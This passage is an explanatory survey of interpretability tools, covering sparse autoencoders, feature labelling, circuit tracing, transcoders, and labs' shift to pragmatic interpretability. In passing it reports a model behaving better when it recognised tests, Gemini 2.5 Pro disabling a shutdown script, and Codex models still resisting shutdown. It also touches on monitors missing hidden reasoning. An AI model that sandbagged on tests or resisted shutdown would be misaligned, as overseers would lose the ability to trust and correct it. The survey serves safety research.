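The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖*f*‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in *f*, so every active feature adds λ to the loss. Activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ.

Suppose an activation has two entries and the dictionary has three directions, [1, 0], [0, 1] and [0.6, 0.8]. The activation [3, 4] is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and it is also 5 times the third. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, but the sparsity penalty is 2λ for the first version and λ for the second, so training favours the second. An encoder whose rows are the same three directions computes strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and with thresholds of 4.5 it keeps only the 5.

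Real dictionaries are much larger. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, where an activation has 3,584 entries, the team trained dictionaries of 16,384 to about a million features. In one series, about 50 features were active on an average token. With 131,072 features, *E* and *D* have about 470 million parameters each, so this dictionary for a single layer is about a tenth of the size of the whole model. The team trained it on 8 billion tokens of text, whose activations take up about 100 tebibytes of disk space. Each training step covered 4,096 activations and took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips, so the full training would have taken about a day.

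The sparsity penalty has a side effect called feature absorption. For the word "short", an ideal dictionary would activate one feature for words beginning with S and another for the word itself. The loss is lower if the feature for "short" also includes the S direction and the general feature stays at zero, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of the words beginning with S and misses the other 5% for no apparent reason. Anyone who looked only at the texts that activate the feature would not notice the gap. A monitor that relied on one feature for deception could miss some cases in the same way.

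### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can name 131,072 features by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. The labelling model receives passages that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation strength at each token, and writes a short description. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries, adapted its labelling method from code that OpenAI published in 2023. In May 2025, Neuronpedia also began giving the model the output words that the feature promotes and telling it to omit padding such as "phrases related to".

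Researchers then need to test how good a label is. OpenAI scored its labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons by using them to predict activations, but classification is now the more common test. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed its usual form, in which a judge model gets the label and a shuffled set of new passages and picks out the ones that activate the feature. The score is the judge's accuracy, so guessing scores 50% when half the passages activate the feature. In a harder variant called fuzzing, some words are highlighted and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

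Labels that are too broad can still score well on classification. The standard test compares a feature's passages with random ones, which are as easy to tell apart here as they were for the Goodfire neurons. If a feature fires only on Colorado, the label "US states" would score nearly as well as the correct one. Passages about Ohio would expose the mistake, but the test doesn't include such near misses.

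A high score also doesn't show that the model has learned the concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared trained models with ones with random parameters. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still differ from word to word, so an autoencoder can find features for particular words and a judge can recognise them.

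Labels also depend on how well the labeller suits the subject matter. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) labelled OpenAI's weight-sparse model, which was trained only on Python code. The standard methods produced labels such as "snippets of code", which would fit nearly everything the model did. They then wrote a labeller specifically for Python, which produced more useful labels, such as "for loop and its iterable".

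### The common stock of tools

TransformerLens is the oldest of the widely used libraries. Neel Nanda wrote the first version in 2022, and Bryce Meyer later took over its maintenance. It loads many open models into one standard layout and uses the same names for the places inside them, so the same few lines of code can record or change the residual stream after layer 5 in any of them. But somebody has to adapt the library to each new model architecture.

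NNsight avoids this by running a model's original code and letting the researcher read or change values as it runs. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, David Bau and others develop it at the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project based at Northeastern University with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF also runs large open models on its own machines, so a researcher without the hardware can write an experiment on a laptop and send it to NDIF to run.

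SAELens trains sparse autoencoders and loads ones that other people have trained. Joseph Bloom started it, and David Chanin now leads its development at Decode, which also runs Neuronpedia (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). In a July 2026 post, Neuronpedia thanked several volunteers for a surge of contributions. EleutherAI maintains Delphi, a library that automates the labelling and scoring described above.

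Neuronpedia makes most of this visible to people who don't write code. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It began as a game in which visitors wrote explanations and a language model scored them. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 he closed the game, which served only one research question, and turned the site into a platform for researchers. Visitors can now look up features, search them by meaning, and steer a model with them. Neuronpedia holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data, and lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Decode also takes public donations.

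The number of available dictionaries grew quickly in the year to December 2026. Google DeepMind released a second set, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025, and Neuronpedia put it online over the following weeks. The set covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions, and includes transcoders as well as autoencoders (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reports that producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active at a time, for most people who want to find features connected with a behaviour.

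In 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released sparse autoencoders for its own open models. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 14 groups of them for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, intended for people who build models as well as people who study them. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page has a dictionary of 32,000 features for one of the smaller models, but visitors can't run their own text through it.

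Running large models became a bottleneck for Neuronpedia. In August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, the software that now runs all of the site's public services (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). It builds on vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models quickly, and adds 34 standard places where researchers can read or change activations. Lin measured interp-engine's throughput on the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash at more than 40 times that of Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library.

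Lin also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other libraries on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix several errors in the other libraries. Such errors matter more when everyone uses the same few tools. If a library returns slightly wrong activations for some model, the error affects every probe and dictionary built with it on that model, and two groups that use the library can confirm each other's wrong result.

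### From a training run to a public page

Feature 2026 in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B is nothing special, which makes it a fair example of how a dictionary reaches the public:

1. Google DeepMind ran 4 billion tokens of text through the model and trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on the activations after layer 5, with a range of sparsity penalties. The one that contains this feature has 68 active features per token on average.
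2. The team uploaded the parameters to Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models, under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them.
3. Researchers can now load the dictionary through SAELens by giving the name of the release and the layer.
4. Neuronpedia ran 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each through the model and the dictionary, and recorded where each feature was active.
5. GPT-4o mini read examples of feature 2026 at work and wrote the label "sequences of tabs".
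6. Neuronpedia published a page with the label, the output words that the feature promotes and suppresses, and how often it is active.

The passages in step 4 total about 4.7 million tokens. Feature 2026 is active on 0.008% of tokens, so it would be active on about 380 of these, enough to write a label from. A feature active on one token in ten million would probably not appear in them at all, although the training text would have contained about 400 examples of it. The features that matter most for safety, such as one for a backdoor's trigger, may well be that rare.

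The list of promoted words on the page doesn't help, because it includes words like "Majefty" and "Ganes" that have nothing to do with tabs. Neuronpedia gets the list by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction, which is unreliable so early in a model.

### Tests against simpler methods

By early 2025 researchers had proposed many designs of autoencoder, and they mostly judged them by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. A common measure is the loss recovered:

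(*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H* − *H*₀)

*H* is the model's ordinary loss at predicting text, *H*\* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and *H*₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0), or 95%, even though a model whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.4 is much worse at predicting text.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with good reconstruction also do well on other measures. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two small open models and scored them on eight measures. One measure is whether a researcher can use the features to make a model answer that Paris is in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French. Another is whether removing a few features stops a classifier from using gender when it predicts people's professions.

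Autoencoders that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn coarse and fine features together in nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals but were much better at keeping concepts separate. Most other designs got worse at this as the dictionary grew. Simpler methods also beat autoencoders on several of the tasks. None of these measures compares the results with a list of the features a model really has, because no such list is available. In April 2026, Chanin added a benchmark to SAELens with 16,000 artificial features, so the true features are known.

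In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders directly with the simplest alternatives. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope dictionaries and had GPT-4o mini write texts that did and did not express each one. The test set included texts that used a related word in a different sense. They tested how well each method detected the concepts and steered the model towards them. For steering, a judge model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply with a 0 on any of them got 0 overall.

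| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |
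| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Taking the difference between two averages, as in the medical chatbot example, beat the autoencoder at both detection and steering. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead of by its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the detection problem lay in the labels. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels are partly at fault and tend to describe particular words when a feature might represent something more abstract. But the better-chosen feature was still no better at detection than counting words, and it steered no better than before.

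Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think AxBench underestimated autoencoders. When they chose and labelled the features with supervision, steering came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. This is an improvement, but LoRA was well behind prompting in AxBench. Supervision also loses part of the advantage of an autoencoder, which is that nobody has to specify the concept beforehand.

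Google DeepMind's own results, from March 2025, had more influence because the team had invested so much in the method. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not seen in training. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. The team had hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would cope better with unfamiliar requests, because an ordinary probe can learn any accidental difference in its training data. A detector with a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples, and one with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

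The experiment covered one kind of task, with plentiful labelled examples, so it is weak evidence about anything else autoencoders might do. The team nevertheless moved away from basic research on them. It later released Gemma Scope 2, writing in the announcement that it had "deprioritized" such research but hoped others would find the dictionaries useful. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new autoencoder designs and more interested in using existing ones to debug strange behaviour.

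### Different seeds, different features

The random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting values for training, affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features each on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same text, changing only the seed. About 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Older designs, which penalise the total strength of the active features rather than their number, learned more consistent features across seeds.

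The toy dictionary above suggests how this can happen. The activation [3, 4] has two exact descriptions, and their losses differ only in the penalty. Across billions of activations, there are probably very many dictionaries with nearly the same loss, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point. Absorption adds to the variety because either of two overlapping features can take over the other's cases.

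Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds can learn different features, which undermines the idea that an autoencoder lists the concepts a model uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's dictionary of features as one useful way of dividing up the activations. A feature that passes a steering test is still good evidence that the model uses a concept, whatever the seed, but a missing feature is very weak evidence that it doesn't, since another run might have found it. An auditor who searches one dictionary for signs of deception and finds none has learned little, and could do better by searching several. McDougall and colleagues included extra seeds for one setting of each kind of dictionary at selected layers, so outsiders can check how much a result depends on the run.

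### Finding what nobody has named

The harmful-intent test and AxBench both start with a concept chosen in advance. Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this explains the disappointing results. Training a probe takes less compute and is more accurate when a researcher has labelled examples of a known concept, but it is impossible when the concept is unknown. Wu and colleagues similarly note that the methods that did best on AxBench need the concept in advance, and think that these methods and sparse autoencoders could complement each other.

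The toxic persona and the fragment-length marker fit this pattern, since nobody had specified either beforehand. Google DeepMind's team also found autoencoders fairly helpful for noticing accidental patterns in its datasets. But these are cases that people chose to report. In AuditBench, well-organised prompts did better than autoencoders at finding unknown flaws, and autoencoders did not reliably help the auditing agents that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested.

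## Tracing a model's steps with open tools

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one layer, but not which earlier features activated them or what they led to. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following these steps, and two months later it released open tools for it. Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph. One such graph showed Claude Opus 4.6 relying on its own sum when auditors had rigged its calculator.

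*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method and tested it mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

### Replacing part of the model

Much of the difficulty comes from the MLPs, whose neurons respond to many inputs at once, so researchers can't easily tell how much one input feature contributed to one output feature. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It is built like a sparse autoencoder, which instead learns to reproduce an activation. Each transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so researchers can follow a chain of features from layer to layer. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues had already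 built graphs from transcoders in 2024.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

*ŷ*ℓ = *D*₁→ℓ *f*₁ + *D*₂→ℓ *f*₂ + … + *D*ℓ→ℓ *f*ℓ

where *f*₁ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer 1, and the table *D*₁→ℓ turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. This shortens the graphs, because models often strengthen the same piece of information at one layer after another. On a prompt that compares Zagreb and Croatia with Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1.

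The researchers then replaced every MLP with the transcoder's predictions and ran the model. With 10 million features, the modified 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, but a 50% match is still too low for studying the original model.

For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a corrected version. It holds the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original model's run on that prompt, and at each layer it adds back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. With these corrections, the output is identical to the original's by construction.

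### Building and pruning the graph

With the attention patterns fixed, the contribution of one feature to a later one is a simple product:

*A* = *a* × *w*

Here *a* is the strength of the earlier feature, and *w* measures how well the direction it writes matches the direction the later feature reads. Suppose a Dallas feature has a strength of 4 and writes [0.5, 0.2], and a Texas feature reads [2, 1]. Then *w* is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, and the contribution is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. If a feature for "state" contributes another 0.9, the Texas feature receives 5.7. If its threshold is 4, it becomes active, which it would not do without the Dallas feature. When the two features are on different tokens, *w* also depends on the fixed attention steps.

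To find out which nodes matter for the answer, the researchers convert the contributions to each node into shares that sum to 1, ignoring signs, then multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths. Suppose the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from the Texas feature and 40% directly from the token "Dallas", and the Texas feature gets 75% of its input from that token and 25% from an error node. The token's influence on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85, and the error node's is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The replacement score, which is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node, is therefore 0.85.

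Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes. The table shows the effect of this pruning on one graph, for a prompt where the model has to complete an acronym. Completeness is a more lenient score than the replacement score because a node still counts in part when only some of its inputs are explained.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
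|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person still has to read what is left, group similar features and label the groups. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues finalized their groups before testing them, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

The graph describes the corrected replacement, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test them by turning a group of features down or up inside the original model. If the graph shows Dallas activating Texas and Texas activating Austin, turning down Dallas will almost automatically weaken Texas because of how researchers intervene, so they learn more from whether the model's answer also changes.

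### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment, the one Amodei describes, on the open model Gemma 2 2B. The prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their graph has these steps:

1. Features for "capital" and "state" become active at those two words.
2. At the word "Dallas", features for Texas become active. The annotated graph groups six of them, in layers 4 to 20.
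3. At the last word, "is", features that promote the names of capital cities become active.
4. The Texas features and the capital-city features together raise the score of "Austin".

They then traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. On the original Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original strength. Before the change, the most likely next word was "Austin", at 44.1%. Afterwards it was "Sacramento", at 30.3%, followed by "San" at 11.2% and "Austin" at 8.7%.

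This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate state, since the injected features contained nothing specific to Sacramento. But the changes were far larger than those that occur naturally. "San" begins the names of several Californian cities, so the injection may also have pushed the model towards California in general. Ameisen and colleagues often need such strong changes too, and suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

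Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes tests that change one step at a time. When he turned down the "capital" features, the model output "Texas". When he turned down the Texas features, it output "Albany", which is still a state capital, but of New York. This test is cleaner than the swap because it doesn't supply a new state.

Besides the route through Texas, the graph contains shortcuts that go straight from Dallas to Austin, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note in an August 2025 report. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has both routes. The shortcuts might explain why Gemma still gave Austin a probability of 8.7% after the swap.

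### From one company's method to a shared one

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public release on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library, circuit-tracer, during an Anthropic fellowship, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode built the graph viewer on Neuronpedia, and the Gemma graphs used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already released as part of Gemma Scope. Anyone can view the Dallas graph in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*.

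Circuit-tracer takes the name of a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, and returns a graph. It doesn't train transcoders, so it only works on models that already have them. Transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library leaves most of their parameters on disk until it needs them. This lets Gemma 2 2B run on a GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory, or on Google Colab's free machines, and the library can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia users don't need a GPU of their own, but in August 2025 their prompts were limited to 64 tokens.

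By then users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the site. The August report brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. EleutherAI had written its own library for attribution graphs and Goodfire had implemented the method internally, so not all the replications used Anthropic's code. They reproduced many of the original findings, although on small models whose behaviour was often less interesting than Haiku's.

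Four of the teams also divided up the work of building and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder, which Lin says would have taken one team longer. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than single-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference wasn't dramatic. The teams advise against making a transcoder as sparse as the final graph should be, and estimate that it should start with 5 to 10 times as many active features as are wanted in the graph, with pruning removing the rest.

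Researchers at other companies have since added transcoders. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), by Zheng Zhao and colleagues at Meta, checks individual steps of a model's written reasoning by building a graph for each one. The team used top-K transcoders, which keep only the K strongest features, so researchers can set the sparsity directly instead of tuning a penalty. According to Lin and colleagues, Hanna and Zhao extended circuit-tracer in 2026 to load these transcoders. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), all the layers share one budget of 360 active features per token, whereas earlier versions gave each layer a fixed number. This raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts.

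*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images.

### Why the model looked where it did

The original method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it, but the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to features at the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers report many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

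At the end of July 2025 Anthropic published an extension that explains attention through pairs of features, one at the word the model is processing and one at a word it attends to. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A week later, the August report noted that nobody had yet reproduced the method on open models.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, solved this in a different way. Its paper *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, a sparse replacement for an attention layer. On a two-layer model, Lorsa and transcoders together recovered the copying mechanism in the Aunt Sally example. OpenMOSS later combined the two on larger models and called the result a Complete Replacement Model. Since April 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia have been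 able to make such graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia hosts them in *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Attention features appear as triangles, and selecting one shows the pairs of features that made it attend from one word to another.

Another approach is to train a model further so that it uses less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this to GPT-2. In ten graphs, the altered model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of words to account for 90% of the attention's contribution. But the graphs describe the altered model, so they can't establish how the original worked.

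### What the graphs leave unexplained, and what they cost

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 of 30 million features active. The share of influence lost in a graph is larger than these error rates, because influence is lost if it passes through any error node. A sample graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With single-layer transcoders, completeness was 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

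Some graphs consist mostly of error nodes. When Haiku refused a malware request that used scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal began. This matters for safety because people trying to get past safeguards often use unusual text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they point out that the published examples are the successes.

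The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents facts about somebody, the explanation may be that the "can't answer" features are inactive, and a standard graph leaves them out.

The computing time required limits who can make transcoders for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100, a high-end GPU, or about 20 days on a machine with eight. One for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on a single H100. Both estimates assume the GPUs run at half their theoretical speed.

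Storage is another obstacle. According to the August report, the activations for a billion tokens, from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, take up more than 130 terabytes. Anthropic stores the activations so that it can shuffle them before training, and found that results were significantly worse without shuffling. The outside teams found that skipping the shuffle made little difference to the finished transcoder. If they are right, a group without a large storage system can refill a small buffer instead. Outsiders can also avoid some of this work by using Gemma Scope 2, in which McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind included models that span several layers.

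### Whether the replacement works in the same way

A transcoder could predict an MLP's output perfectly on its training text and still compute it differently. Researchers call the degree to which the two computations match mechanistic faithfulness. In the Copenhagen example, the graph with separate transcoders for each layer shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which they strengthen each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but less faithful.

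Ameisen and colleagues checked faithfulness by switching off each feature and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.72 over 20 prompts. They also made the same disturbance in the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the errors grew considerably over later layers. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, were slightly less faithful by this test.

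Arithmetic gives a more specific reason for doubt. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph shows one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Turning down the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98 instead of 95, so the features affect the answer. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, but the graphs don't recover this structure. The August report says that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into many separate features, because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry.

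Something similar happened in Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. The task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some of the transcoder's features made sense, such as one that responds only when the first year ends in a number near 11. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task. The overall account of the mechanism differed from the one Hanna and colleagues had reached with another method. According to the August report, the features are probably narrow because of how sparse transcoders learn.

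The scores may not reliably show which transcoder is more faithful. In one experiment for the August report, the teams trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The gap (KL divergence) narrowed from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

Piotrowski later questioned whether circuit tracing needs transcoders at all. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features are copies of single neurons. These copies accounted for over half of feature activations in late layers. When the researchers retrained one transcoder with about 32,000 features from a different random seed, 9,800 features had a close match, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. Most of the other features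 changed from run to run, so a graph that depends on them may partly reflect the random seed.

The team also built replacement models directly from the strongest neurons. With a small trained correction, these models predicted the original model's output better than transcoders did, though they reconstructed the MLPs' activations less well. This supports Cammarata's view that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Using neurons would also avoid most of the training compute. The team has already used them to trace features for distress in Gemma 3 27B.

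Transcoders still do better than neurons in some respects. Google DeepMind's transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at the usual levels of sparsity. They also had features for specific two-word phrases, which fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. A graph built from neurons could therefore miss a behaviour that depends on a specific phrase, such as a backdoor triggered by that phrase.

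## How laboratories, universities and volunteers divide the work

Anthropic developed circuit tracing as part of a long-term plan to understand a model completely by splitting it into parts and working out how they interact. In December 2026 the company said that its interpretability team had largely moved on to other work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Barez and colleagues call the old aim ambitious interpretability and the new one pragmatic interpretability. The choice between them affects which tools the laboratories build and so which tools everyone else gets.

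### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Lindsey's main reason is that developers already need help. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read text may catch less. Incidents such as the attack on the GitHub project have also created a need for people who can work out why a model misbehaved and explain it publicly. The team still does some basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

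The change is part of a larger one at Anthropic. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained its own change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The team starts from the goal that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, should turn out well. It advises researchers to choose a stepping stone towards that goal, called a North Star, and then a proxy task that measures progress on today's models. If the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task might be to suppress test awareness in a current model that has it. The team recommends trying prompting,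 steering, probes and reading the model's reasoning first, and inventing a new method only if these fail.

Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misalignment rate on the company's tests was 0%, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, yet sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of work, did no better. Nanda and colleagues doubt that anything the vector encoded besides test awareness caused the rise.

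The team had learned a similar lesson from its own work on autoencoders. In the first half of 2024 it made them better at reconstructing activations, but Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he doesn't think he learned much from this. The team learned more from trying autoencoders on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests, where linear probes did better.

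Sometimes the simplest method is enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The team never needed to look at an activation. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not cover other models.)

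Nanda and colleagues also doubt that anyone will soon reverse-engineer a large model completely. Feature dictionaries leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away. When a researcher removes a component, the rest of the network partly compensates, so the experiment is misleading about what the component did. Models now use long chains of reasoning and tool calls, which are much harder to trace than a single prediction.

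They still want some researchers to pursue the ambitious aim, but claim that one more researcher would probably do more good on a pragmatic project. They want work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly value work that would matter if AGI arrives in two to five years. Anthropic's horizon is much shorter, at 6 to 18 months.

Nanda and colleagues work inside a company, but they deny that they prefer useful work because their employer does, saying that they have a lot of autonomy. They point out that people outside the AGI companies, such as Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, have argued for broadly the same approach.

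### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao of OpenAI published a reply of sorts four days later, speaking for himself, not his team. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the picture that builds up can be wrong. A proper debugger shows the programmer many mistaken assumptions at once. A similar view inside a model would help most with questions that outward behaviour can't settle, such as whether the model is scheming.

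His other argument is that future models may be very different from today's, and developers have a better chance of knowing when a safety method will stop working if they know why it works. If they only know that it has worked so far, they may get no warning.

Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones simulated from its written description, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to move gradually towards the strict ones. This gradual approach creates an incentive problem, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier ones. Gao wants the field to value rigour more.

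As a sign of progress, Gao cites a 2022 circuit for working out which of two people a sentence refers to. It contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. OpenAI's weight-sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But OpenAI trained those models from scratch to be simple, so the comparison shows less about whether existing models can be simplified, as Gao partly acknowledges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports the encouraging result that making models both bigger and sparser gave better models with simpler circuits.

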